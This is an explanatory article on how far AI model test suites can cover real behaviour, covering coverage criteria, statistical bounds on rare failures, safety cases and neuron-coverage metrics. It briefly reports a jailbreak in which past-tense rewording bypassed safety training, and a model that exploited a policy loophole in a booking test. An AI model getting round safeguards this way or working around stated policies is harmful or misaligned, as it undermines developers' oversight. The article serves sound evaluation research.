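# Can adaptive or autonomous testing close the gap between test suites and the range of an AI model's behaviour?

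## What it means for tests to cover a model's behaviour

Test coverage measures how much of a system a set of tests exercises. Engineers have computed it for ordinary software since the 1960s, and researchers are now trying to define it for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models respond to text with more text or, when developers have connected them to other software, with a series of actions. Developers test a model before release to learn how well it works and whether it does harm. They run hundreds or thousands of tests, while users of a popular model send it billions of requests a day. Two approaches might narrow that gap: adaptive testing, which uses earlier results to choose the next case, and autonomous testing, in which an AI system writes, runs and scores the cases itself.

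### The parts of a test

A test case is one input or scenario together with a way of scoring the result, and a test suite is a collection of test cases. Software engineers define a test case more strictly. The glossary in imbus' *The software testing technical terms*, which follows the international standard ISO 29119, lists its parts as preconditions, inputs, actions, expected results and postconditions. For a program that computes sales tax, the expected result is a single number, but tests of language models seldom have such a simple expected result. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out that one input can have many valid outputs, which weakens any check against a stored answer. So a test needs a judge, which is the person, program or model that decides whether a result counts as a failure.

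Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a test in which an AI support agent must handle a refund for a frustrated customer. A program checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, refunded no more than 100 and sent a confirmation, and that the database shows the refund as processed. A second language model rates whether the agent showed empathy and explained the outcome clearly. The guide recommends running each test several times because outputs vary from run to run. An agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts passes three in a row only about 42% of the time. Grading can also be wrong, as when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking test because it found a loophole in the policy and got the user a better result than the test allowed for.

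The input space is the set of all texts the model could receive, and the output space is the set of all texts or action sequences it could produce. Testers usually care about the coarser behaviour space, which consists of inputs and outputs described by the features that matter to them, such as topic, honesty or harm. Two refund conversations that differ only in the customer's surname are separate points in the output space but, for nearly every purpose, the same point in the behaviour space.

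The deployment distribution is how often each kind of input occurs in real use, and it is very uneven. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) classified a representative sample of conversations and found that practical guidance, information seeking and writing together made up nearly 80% of them, while computer programming had a fairly small share. A suite that gave every topic equal weight would misrepresent what most users experience, but one that copied the real proportions would contain very few tests of the rarer topics.

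Adaptive and autonomous testing are different, though people often confuse them. Adaptive testing needs no AI. Some computerised school exams, for example, pick a harder question after a right answer. Testing would be autonomous but not adaptive if a language model wrote a thousand cases in one go and then scored them all. Adaptivity affects which tests are run, while autonomy affects who does the work and therefore how many tests a developer can run. Anthropic's auditing agents, which play users in long adversarial conversations with a model, combine the two. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) grants that automated attack-finding can reach more of the unusual cases, but argues that even highly adaptive testing remains finite and keeps a recognisable pattern of inputs and constraints.

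### How large the output space is

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Take a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and an answer of 100 tokens, roughly a short paragraph. Any of the 100,000 tokens could stand in each of the 100 positions, so the number of possible answers is

(10^5)^100 = 10^500.

Test suites are tiny by comparison. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual evaluation set at hundreds to thousands of queries, compared with billions a day in deployment. Some suites are larger. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, has 15,908 questions across 57 tasks, according to *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (Ashoff and Rodu, 2026), and BIG-bench has 204 tasks, most with between a hundred and a thousand examples. But by mid-2025 people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages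 a day, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. That is about 29,000 a second, so users sent as many messages as MMLU has questions in a little over half a second. Use has probably grown, since OpenAI now has more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026).

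Real use also covers very little of the output space. At 2.5 billion answers a day, ChatGPT would produce about 10^15 answers in a thousand years, compared with 10^500 possible outputs. The gap that matters in practice is between thousands of tests and billions or trillions of uses, and the size of the output space has little bearing on it.

Conversation makes the count larger. Ten exchanges, each with 100 tokens from the user and 100 from the model, come to 2,000 tokens and 10^10,000 possible transcripts. A reply in the ninth exchange can depend on something in the second, so a tester who tries each message separately may never see problems that appear only in the full conversation. Tools increase the range further, because an agent that searches the web, edits files or changes a database receives part of its input from the outside world, and its own actions alter what it receives later.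 Anthropic notes that mistakes in such agents can propagate and compound.

A model's output can also vary when the input stays the same, because the model usually picks its tokens partly at random. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) criticises existing safety evaluations for testing many inputs but often drawing only one output for each. A suite like this can sample the input space widely and still miss most of what the model might do with each input.

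### Why the raw count settles little

No one can test all 10^500 possibilities, but that does not by itself make a small set of tests inadequate. A program that adds two 64-bit numbers has about 10^38 possible inputs, and engineers are content to check a handful because they can read the code and see why the program should handle untested inputs as it handled the tested ones. Testers of an AI model need a similar reason to generalise from their tests, and the number of possible inputs does not determine whether they have one.

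Nearly all strings of 100 tokens are gibberish that no user would type and a trained language model would almost never produce. Among the strings that do occur, most differences don't matter. For example, "your refund is on its way" and "we have sent your refund" serve the same purpose. Grouping such strings together greatly reduces the number of cases that tests need to cover.

Testers can group inputs wrongly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, cites research in which rewording a harmful request in the past tense bypassed a model's safety training. A tester would very likely have grouped the two wordings together and tried only one. Testers also cannot ignore gibberish. Ashoff and Rodu observe that nothing restricts a model's input to proper grammar, and that both nonsense and sense can lead to undesirable output. Any claim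 that a set of inputs is equivalent is a hypothesis about the model and needs evidence.

How big is the problem after grouping? Answers often refer to the "dimension" of model behaviour, a word that covers at least three quantities.

- The number of raw coordinates is how many values it takes to write something down. An answer of 100 tokens has 100 coordinates, each with 100,000 settings. A table of scores on 1,000 test cases gives every model 1,000 coordinates.
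- The number of independent directions of variation is how many of those values move separately. If every model that does well on one arithmetic question does well on all the others, a thousand arithmetic scores carry little more information than one. Researchers call an estimate of this number the effective dimensionality.
- The number of distinct kinds of behaviour is a count of categories. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), for instance, sorts messages into 53 categories and uses them to track how many different capabilities each user has tried. Someone else could draw the lines to get 20 categories, or 5,000.

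None of these numbers determines the others. Suppose a model gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation out of a million. That failure adds almost nothing to the variation in any table of scores, so it will not show up as a direction. It is still a kind of behaviour, and possibly the one the developer most needed to know about. Evidence that scores vary along only a few directions would help anyone who wants to estimate overall performance from a few tests, but it would not show that a few tests can find every kind of failure.

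### Where coverage comes from

A glossary from the software testing board SLSTB, again following ISO 29119, defines coverage as the percentage of specified coverage items that a test suite has exercised. Someone must therefore list the items before anyone can compute coverage. A coverage criterion is the rule that produces this list by dividing something into units, and it counts how many of those units the tests reach.

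In ordinary software, coverage is measured over parts of the program's code, such as lines and branches. Statement coverage, or line coverage, is the share of executable lines that the tests run. Branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes that the tests produce, so full branch coverage requires each "if" to come out both true and false. Suppose a refund program has one rule: if the amount is at most 100, pay it. A single test with an amount of 50 runs every line, which gives 100% statement coverage but only 50% branch coverage, because the condition is never false. A second test with an amount of 500 brings branch coverage to 100%. Both tests would still pass if the programmer had forgotten to exclude negative amounts.

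Stricter criteria soon become impossible to meet. Path coverage requires tests to follow every route through the program. Twenty "if" statements in a row make 2^20 routes, a little over a million, and a loop can make the number infinite.

Low coverage is a good sign that testers have missed something, but high coverage doesn't rule that out, since a suite can execute every line without checking the result. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (Al-Ahmad, Harshvardhan and colleagues, 2026) compared test suites that ten configurations of language models wrote for 100 pieces of code, using four different prompts. Line and branch coverage were close to the maximum for every combination of configuration and prompt. The researchers then planted small faults in the code and counted how many each suite caught. The average ranged from 90.2% to 96.2% across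 the ten configurations, a difference that could not be seen in the coverage figures.

Code coverage is a limited measure even for ordinary software, and it doesn't work for neural networks. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) found that, for most of the networks it examined, a single randomly chosen input achieved 100% code coverage while activating fewer than 10% of the neurons. The code that runs a typical network is a fairly short sequence of multiplications and additions, and practically all of it executes whatever the input. Whether the answer is good or terrible depends on the weights, the millions or billions of numbers set during training. A behaviour such as apologising to an angry customer therefore has no line of code of its own for a test to cover.

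Researchers have responded by looking for other lists of things to cover. Pei and colleagues counted neurons, and *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Transformer-based Language Models* (2026) examines how well such counts work for language models. Ma and colleagues argue for covering semantic paths, and suggest clusters of prompts with similar meaning, or combinations of task type, style and complexity. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) measures coverage of the requirements written in a prompt. It steers the model's attention towards one requirement at a time, and treats that requirement as covered if the model then assigns the test case at least as high a probability as before. For AI agents, *AgentAssay* (2026) takes the geometric mean of five coverage figures, including one for tools and one for the underlying models the agent should support, so a zero on any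 of them makes the total zero.

Each of these measures gives coverage as a percentage of a list the researcher chose. A program's branches exist before anyone tests them, but topics, clusters and requirements depend on someone having thought of them or on a method for drawing boundaries. A kind of failure outside the list does not lower the score.

### Three aims of testing

Whether a test suite covers enough depends on what the developer wants from it, and people who disagree about testing often have different aims.

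One aim of testing is to estimate an average, such as the share of refund conversations that the support agent gets wrong. The size of the output space hardly matters for this. A random sample of conversations gives a usable failure rate, with a margin of error that depends mainly on sample size, just as an opinion poll of a thousand people works about as well in a large country as in a small one. But the sample has to come from the deployment distribution, or something close to it, and a reliable judge has to score it.

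Another purpose of testing is to discover kinds of failure. The developer wants at least one example of each thing that can go wrong, preferably before customers find it, and the fiftieth example of a known fault adds almost nothing. Random sampling is wasteful here, which is much of the appeal of adaptive methods. However, a search that targets failures gives no direct estimate of how common they are. The search also has no natural end, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that testing before release cannot anticipate all future failure modes, given how many uses people find for these models.

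The most demanding aim is to bound the worst case by showing that no input, or none that a determined attacker could find, leads to a result beyond some limit. A single counterexample refutes such a claim, but no number of passed tests can establish it without a further assumption about how untested inputs relate to tested ones. Mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds. Computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours, according to the same report.

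If the support agent gets through 1,000 randomly sampled conversations without an error, its failure rate is very probably below 1%, which may be all the help desk manager wanted to know. But the rate could still be one in a thousand, which would mean about a thousand failures over a million conversations, of kinds nobody has seen yet. The result also gives almost no assurance that the agent would hold out against a customer who spends an afternoon trying to talk it into a refund of 10,000.

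## How many tests each kind of assurance needs

Suppose the developer of the refund agent has a suite of 3,000 test cases, and a judge marks each result as a pass or a failure. The suite is easily large enough to estimate an average. Showing that a failure happens less than once in ten million queries would take 10,000 times as many cases. The suite also puts almost no limit on the worst case once more than a handful of features matter.

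### Estimating an average

Let p be the true share of conversations that the agent gets wrong. Score each test 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, so that the average score is p. The variance of a single score, meaning its average squared distance from p, is

p(1 − p)^2 + (1 − p)p^2 = p(1 − p).

Variances of independent scores add up, so the total over n tests has variance np(1 − p). Dividing the total by n gives the observed failure rate and divides the variance by n^2, which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The square root is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the observed rate and the true one:

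standard error = sqrt(p(1 − p)/n).

The product p(1 − p) is largest when p is 0.5, so with 3,000 tests the standard error is at most sqrt(0.25/3,000), or 0.0091. About 95% of random samples give an estimate within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate, so the margin of error is at most 1.8 percentage points. If the agent fails about 5% of the time, the margin is 0.8 points. The margin doesn't depend on the number of possible conversations or the number of features that describe them. Halving the margin takes four times as many tests.

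Comparing two models takes more tests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated that a comparison needs about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the rate of harmful answers from 1% to 0.5%.

These figures assume a representative sample and a reliable judge. They also assume that the draws are independent and the system's configuration stays fixed, two conditions that Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, takes from traditional software engineering. Test suites for language models often break the independence condition, because their writers produce many prompts from a few templates and a model that fails on one prompt tends to fail on others from the same template. The standard correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template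 and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the 3,000 tests give about as much information as 880 independent ones, and the largest margin of error grows from 1.8 to 3.3 percentage points.

Even n is sometimes unclear. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which the model gave a response worse than a fixed refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not say how many were worse than the refusal. Readers can therefore estimate the share of prompts that can go wrong (between 0.33% and 3.09%), but they can't work out the share of responses that do, which is the rate users would encounter.

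Running more tests doesn't help if the test prompts differ from real use. Kaur compared two public collections of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries, and found that the benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The benchmarks were designed to contain attacks, and most users don't attack, so the failure rate on such a benchmark can't be taken as the failure rate in use. Similarly, a judge that misses half the failures will halve the estimated failure rate whether the suite has 3,000 cases or 3 million.

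### Bounding a rare failure

Suppose all 3,000 tests pass. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If 3,000 tests produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.1% at 95% confidence. A rate of 0.1% would still produce a million failures in a billion queries. One failure in the 3,000 tests would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

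By the same rule, showing that a rate is below p takes n ≈ 3/p clean tests. A rate below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean cases, and one below one in ten million takes about 30 million. The largest of the eight public suites of safety tests that Kaur examined had 2,100 cases.

The same formula applies to random testing for finding failures. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure at least once when it occurs once in 10,000 conversations, the developer needs about 30,000 random conversations. If there are 100 different failures, each that rare, a 95% chance of seeing all of them takes about 76,000. These numbers apply to cases drawn at random, and Kaur leaves open whether adaptive search could need fewer.

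A clean run, in which no prompt produces a harmful response, can be strong evidence about fairly common failures. By Kaur's figures, a clean run of 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely from a model with a harm rate of 0.5% as from one with a rate of 1%. For rates of 0.05% and 0.1%, the ratio is only 1.3, so the same run hardly distinguishes the two models. Critics are therefore wrong to dismiss safety benchmarks altogether, since they can provide strong evidence about common harms, but developers are also wrong to cite a clean benchmark as evidence about very rare ones.

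The number of tests needed also depends on the formula used. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes that regulators certify AI systems with Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far an average can stray from its true value. After 3,000 tests without a failure, it only puts the failure rate below sqrt(ln 20/6,000), or 2.2%, which is 22 times the limit from the rule of three. Showing that the rate is below one in ten million would require about 1.5 × 10^14 tests. The inequality works for any score between 0 and 1, so it suits graded results, but it is poorly suited to rare pass-or-fail events. *Bounding the Black Box* acknowledges that developers might have to abandon models that are in fact safe enough.

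ChatGPT's users send 2.5 billion messages a day, or 30 million in about 17 minutes, so computing power need not be the obstacle to running 30 million tests. Judging the results is harder. A judge that wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000 would raise 30,000 false alarms over 30 million good answers, and somebody would have to check each one. A more lenient judge would raise fewer false alarms but might miss the one real failure.

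### Bounding the worst case

The assumption that usually connects untested inputs to tested ones in a worst-case claim is that nearby inputs have similar results.

Describe every input by d features, each running from 0 to 1, and let f(x) be the severity of the failure at input x. Assume that severity changes by at most L per unit of distance, where L is the Lipschitz constant:

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L × distance(x, y).

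Suppose the tests show a severity of at most ε at every tested point. The covering radius r is the largest distance from any point of the space to its nearest test. Now take any input x, and let b be the nearest test. The severity at b is at most ε and x is at most r away, so

f(x) ≤ f(b) + L × distance(x, b) ≤ ε + L × r.

Since x could be any input, the worst failure anywhere is at most ε + Lr. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) proves this bound for attacks on models that score the steps of another model's reasoning. It also proves that the fraction of a space that tests have covered cannot replace the radius r in such a guarantee.

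The remaining question is how small r can be with 3,000 tests. If the distance between two inputs is their difference on the feature where they differ most, each test covers a cube centred on it with sides of length 2r. The n cubes can fill the whole space, which has volume 1, only if n(2r)^d is at least 1, so r must be at least half of n^(−1/d). Other ways of measuring distance change the factor of one half but not the exponent.

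| Features (d) | n^(−1/d) for 3,000 tests | Tests needed to bring n^(−1/d) down to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 100 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 10 billion |
| 100 | 0.92 | 10^100 |

This is the curse of dimensionality. With two features, 3,000 tests form a fine mesh, but with 100 features they leave the radius no smaller than a single test in the middle of the space, which is already within 0.5 of every other point. Getting the radius below 0.5 would take at least one test for each of the space's 2^100 corners, or about 10^30 tests, because a cube with sides shorter than 1 can contain only one corner.

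If severity runs from 0 to 1 and every test scored 0.01 or below, the bound with L = 1 is at best about 0.02 for two features and 0.51 for 100. With L = 10, it is at best about 0.10 for two features. For five features it is above 1, the top of the scale, so it rules out no severity.

The Lipschitz assumption is also demanding, because L has to hold between every pair of inputs, including pairs that nobody has tried. Finding two similar inputs with very different results gives testers a lower bound on L, but no number of tested pairs can rule out a larger value among the untested ones.

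The features must also capture everything that affects severity. If two inputs agree on all d features, the distance between them is zero and the formula requires equal severity. The past-tense attack violates this requirement because the original request and its rewording share topic, tone and intent but can get different answers. No finite L can account for that difference unless tense is one of the features. Shihab and Afrin make a similar point about their own grid of 25 attack types, noting that two attacks of the same type can differ greatly in meaning. Adding features fixes the problem but increases d, and with it the number of tests.

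Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, rejected continuity assumptions for software outright, because digital systems jump from one output to another. Such assumptions are somewhat more plausible for neural networks, which consist mostly of smooth operations, so a language model's probabilities change gradually with the numbers that represent its input. But the smallest change a user can make to a text is one token, and inserting "not" may reverse what the model should do. If different texts are always some distance apart, a finite L always exists for texts of limited length, but it may be so large that the bound rules nothing out. Anyone who wants to use the bound for a language model has to show that L is small enough, which black-box testing alone can't do.

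### Earlier results from aircraft and cars

Engineers faced the same problem decades ago, when computers took over the controls of aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA considered a system that may fail with a probability of at most 10^-9 on a ten-hour flight. At that limit, the average time to a failure is about 10^10 hours. Testers running one copy should expect to wait 1.14 million years for a failure, and with 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years. Butler and Finelli assumed that the failure probability per input is constant and that testers treat the program as a black box under real operating conditions. They argued that a changing failure probability would make the problem harder.

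They allowed one exception. Testing may be feasible for a system that receives few inputs and that testers can run much faster than real time. If a program gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. Language models share part of this advantage, since a developer can run many copies in parallel and need not wait for real customers, but they receive far more inputs. Suppose a developer wants at most one catastrophic answer a year from a service with 2.5 billion queries a day, or about one in 900 billion. By the rule of three, showing this would take almost 3 trillion tests without a catastrophic answer, or three years of the service's entire traffic.

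Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result by asking what an observer should believe after a long run without failures. They assumed that failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate, and that the observer starts with no knowledge of that rate. After t0 hours of perfect working, the probability of surviving another t hours is

t0 / (t0 + t).

A system that has run for t0 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another t0 hours without failure. Aircraft regulators wanted fewer than one catastrophic failure in 10^9 hours, but an observer would need to see 10^9 hours of failure-free operation just to predict a median time to failure of 10^9 hours. If we count queries instead of hours, a model that passes 3,000 tests without a failure has an even chance of handling the next 3,000 queries without one, and about a three-in-a-million chance of doing so for the next billion.

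Fixing faults as they turn up can make a program more reliable, but the improvement tends to slow. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control program whose testers worked this way. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total running time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated time between failures grew less than fourfold. Testers find and remove the frequent faults early, and the remaining ones take longer to find and matter less. The number of faults found is therefore a bad guide to how often a system will fail. In a study of large IBM products, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in some 5,000 years of running. Zhao calculates that removing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

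The best-known calculation of this kind is about driverless cars. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) took the 2013 death rate for American drivers, 1.09 per 100 million miles, as known and fixed. They then used the same formula that gives the rule of three. Driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are at least as safe. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

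Testing takes more miles if deaths do occur. Estimating the death rate to within 20% takes 8.8 billion miles, and showing that the cars are 20% safer than people takes 11 billion, or about 500 years for the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a test based on injuries needs only 3.9 million miles without one, which the fleet could drive in two months. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot show by test driving alone that their cars are safe from fatal crashes, and will also need simulation, focused tests of components, and pilot projects.

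Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, corrected a common misreading of their earlier argument, that it set a fixed numerical limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, beyond which testing is useless. The limit depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing someone will pay for. Faster computers had by then made very long simulated tests feasible, so the main doubt had become whether the test equipment and the judge of the results could be trusted. Developers who let one language model grade another face much the same doubt.

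### Other evidence that can replace tests

The standard reply to these calculations is that nobody starts from complete ignorance, and an engineer who already has good reason to think a system safe needs fewer tests to confirm it. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) reworked the driving problem with conservative Bayesian inference, which starts from a modest prior belief and assumes the worst case consistent with it. In its example, 69 million miles without a death were enough, compared with 275 million under RAND's method.

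That reduces testing by three quarters, which is useful but doesn't close a gap of several orders of magnitude. Littlewood and Strigini showed why larger reductions are suspect. In one of their examples, an observer who is willing to test for a thousand hours wants to conclude that the median time to failure is a million hours. The observer can reach that conclusion only by more or less believing it at the outset. A good record with earlier products doesn't justify such a belief. After n successes in n attempts, an observer who started with no knowledge of the success rate should give the next attempt a (n + 1)/(n + 2) probability of success. For a company that has released ten safe models, the probability that the eleventh is safe would be 11/12, and even this assumes that the new model resembles the old ones.

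Old test results lose value in much the same way when conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers an autonomous vehicle that moves from one driving environment to another. A thousand failure-free scenarios in the old environment replaced only about 120 in the new one, and adding more old scenarios eventually stopped helping. Language models change with every version and gain new users and tools between versions, so their developers should probably expect a similar loss of value.

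Using a program's structure can reduce the number of tests further, because regions where proof rules out failure need no sampling. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) describes a method that analyses a program's paths, computes the exact failure probability where it can, and samples only the regions that the analysis can't resolve. Suppose proof rules out failure in 99% of a program's use and the developer wants an overall failure rate below one in ten million. The remaining 1% must then fail less than once in 100,000 uses, so the developer needs 300,000 failure-free samples from that region instead of 30 million from the program's full range of use.

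A language model has no readable paths of this kind, but the software around it does. If ordinary code refuses every refund above 100, a developer can read that code and conclude that no conversation will get a customer 10,000 in one payment. The worst-case claim then depends on a few lines of code instead of on the model. This works only for harms that a simple rule can detect, which excludes bad medical advice, for example. Proofs are also limited because they apply to a formal description of a system, and that description may be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody collects figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

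Adding a second safeguard does not reduce the testing needed, because verifying that joint failures are rare enough takes as much testing as verifying the whole system. If an agent and a separate filter each miss one attack in 10,000, together they should miss one in 100 million only if their failures are independent. Butler and Finelli examined this assumption for flight software that runs several teams' versions of one program and takes a vote among their outputs. They cite an experiment with 27 versions and a million inputs, in which versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. A filter and an agent that learned from similar text may well miss the same disguised request.

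Developers can also limit how much depends on the tests. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) mentions a scheme called confidence bootstrapping, in which a company releases a system in stages and safe operation at one stage supports a somewhat stronger prediction for the next. This suits harms that a company can notice and survive, but not harms so severe that even one occurrence would be unacceptable.

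For AI, much of this evidence would end up in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined a small fragment of an argument that a model would not help with cyberattacks. All seven components of the fragment had to be true, so 95% confidence in the whole required 99.3% confidence in each (0.993^7 is about 0.95). If one component were a claim that some failure rate is below 0.1%, the rule of three would not be strict enough. At 99.3% confidence, that claim takes about 5,000 clean tests, so the 3,000-case suite would fall short even with a perfect score. Barrett and colleagues note that several different arguments for the same claim could relax the requirement. How far they relax it would depend on whether the arguments can all be wrong for the same reason.

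## Coverage measured inside the network

The calculations so far treat a model as a black box, using only the test inputs and a judge's marks for the outputs. Developers who have the model's weights can also record the activity inside the network. Since 2017, software engineers have used these recordings to look for an equivalent of code coverage, hoping that tests which exercise more of a network will find more of its faults.

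### Neuron coverage

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the previous layer, applies a simple function and passes the result, called its activation, to the next layer. Pei and colleagues, who introduced neuron coverage with their testing system DeepXplore, pointed out that a neuron has less influence on later layers when its activation is low, and none when it is zero. An inactive neuron is therefore a bit like a line of code that never runs.

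To compute neuron coverage, the tester picks a threshold t and counts the neurons that exceed it at least once:

neuron coverage = (neurons whose activation exceeds t on at least one test) / (all neurons).

Suppose a network has four neurons, and three tests produce these activations:

| | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Neuron D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Test 2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
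| Test 3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

With a threshold of 0.5, test 1 covers A and test 2 covers B, so coverage rises from 25% to 50%. Test 3 activates A and B again, so coverage stays at 50%. With a threshold of 0.25, test 2 also covers C and test 3 also covers D, so coverage reaches 100%. With a threshold of 0.8, the tests cover only B, and coverage is 25%.

Test 3 is the only one that activates A and B together, but neuron coverage doesn't count combinations. Pei and colleagues illustrate the danger of untested combinations with a network that tells faces from cars and has one neuron for noses and another for the colour red. The network might mistake a red-nosed clown for a car, and random tests would seldom include a clown. Neuron coverage wouldn't require one either, because a picture of an ordinary face and a picture of a red car would cover both neurons.

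DeepXplore takes several networks trained for the same job and changes an image step by step until they disagree about it, while also trying to activate neurons that earlier tests left inactive. If one network would turn left and the others right, at least one is probably wrong, so the tester doesn't need to know the correct answer. The system found thousands of errors in 15 networks. One driving network steered correctly when shown a photograph of a road, but into the guardrail when the photograph was slightly darkened. DeepXplore's inputs achieved 34.4% higher neuron coverage than the same number of random ones. However, the search rewarded disagreement directly, so the number of errors doesn't show how much coverage contributed. Pei and colleagues warn that high neuron coverage alone may not expose many errors.

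### Finer criteria

DeepGauge, a 2018 system, introduced several finer criteria. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) defines them formally. Most of them first require running the training data through the network and recording each neuron's lowest and highest activation. If the four neurons in the example form a single layer and each had a range of 0 to 0.8, the scores are as follows.

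| Criterion | What it counts | Score in the example |
|---|---|---|
| k-multisection coverage | Sections reached, after dividing each neuron's training range into k equal sections | 75% (6 of 8 sections, with k = 2) |
| Boundary coverage | Activations below or above the training range, with two targets per neuron | 12.5% (1 of 8 targets) |
| Strong-activation coverage | Neurons that go above their training range | 25% (1 of 4 neurons) |
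| Top-k coverage | Neurons that are among the k most active in their layer on at least one test | 50% (2 of 4 neurons, with k = 1) |

The same three tests score from 12.5% to 75%, or 100% on neuron coverage with a low threshold. A coverage percentage is therefore meaningless without the criterion and its settings.

Another group of criteria follows modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), a strict standard for high-integrity software. MC/DC requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) describes the version for neural networks, which treats the neurons in one layer as conditions and each neuron in the next layer as a decision. The tester needs two tests between which one condition neuron and the decision neuron change but the rest of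 the condition neuron's layer doesn't. Each of the two neurons can change in sign or in value, so there are four variants. On one network that reads handwritten digits, the same tests achieved 0% coverage under the sign-sign variant and 100% under the value-value variant. The method is slow because it compares tests in pairs, and a suite of 3,000 tests contains about 4.5 million pairs.

Surprise adequacy, which Kim, Feldt and Yoo proposed in 2019, does not count parts of the network at all. It measures how unusual a test's activations are compared with those from the training data. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, explain its two versions. One estimates the probability density p of activations in the training data and defines

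surprise = −log p(activations of the test).

The other measure of surprise compares the distance from the test to the nearest training example of the same class with the distance from that example to the nearest one of a different class. Surprise coverage divides the range of surprise values into sections and counts how many contain at least one of the suite's tests. A suite scores well if it has tests at every level, from typical to very odd.

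NLC, a criterion from 2023, measures how neurons vary together. For neurons a and b, the covariance over a test suite is

cov(a, b) = average of (a − mean of a) × (b − mean of b).

The covariance between two neurons is positive if their activations tend to rise together, negative if one tends to rise as the other falls, and near zero if they are unrelated. NLC adds up the absolute values of these covariances within each layer, including each neuron's covariance with itself, which is its variance. This captures combinations that neuron coverage misses, but NLC can fall when the tester adds a test, because a neuron's variance shrinks if the new activation lies within about one standard deviation of the mean. The variant NLC+ skips tests that would lower the total, so its result depends on the order of the tests.

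### Whether higher coverage means better tests

Simple neuron coverage reaches its maximum quickly. Usman and colleagues found that 1,000 of the 10,000 standard test images were enough to reach it on LeNet-5, a small network that reads handwritten digits. On another digit-reading network, 800 images of a single digit gave 100% coverage at a threshold of zero, so a test suite with no other digits would have counted as complete. The threshold also strongly affects coverage in larger networks. On a network that recognises objects in photographs, the full test set gave 99% coverage at a threshold of 0.5 and 14% at 0.75.

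The finer criteria leave more room for improvement, but early experiments supporting them had a flaw. Researchers typically added adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to make the network give a wrong answer) to a test set and reported that coverage rose. Chen and colleagues pointed out that any extra tests might have done the same. In a pilot experiment, 5,000 photographs gave a k-multisection coverage of 58.53%. Adding 5,000 adversarial examples raised it to 63.83%, while adding 5,000 ordinary photographs instead raised it to 64.50%.

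They then repeated the comparison with test sets of equal size, on nine combinations of network and dataset that included image recognition, driving and speech. For each network and method of attack, they built 500 test sets with different proportions of adversarial examples and checked whether coverage rose with the proportion. On sets of 1,000, k-multisection coverage had at least a moderate positive correlation with the proportion in only one of 29 cases, and a negative correlation in 13. Strong-activation coverage did best among the criteria that count neurons, with at least a moderate positive correlation in five of the 29 cases.

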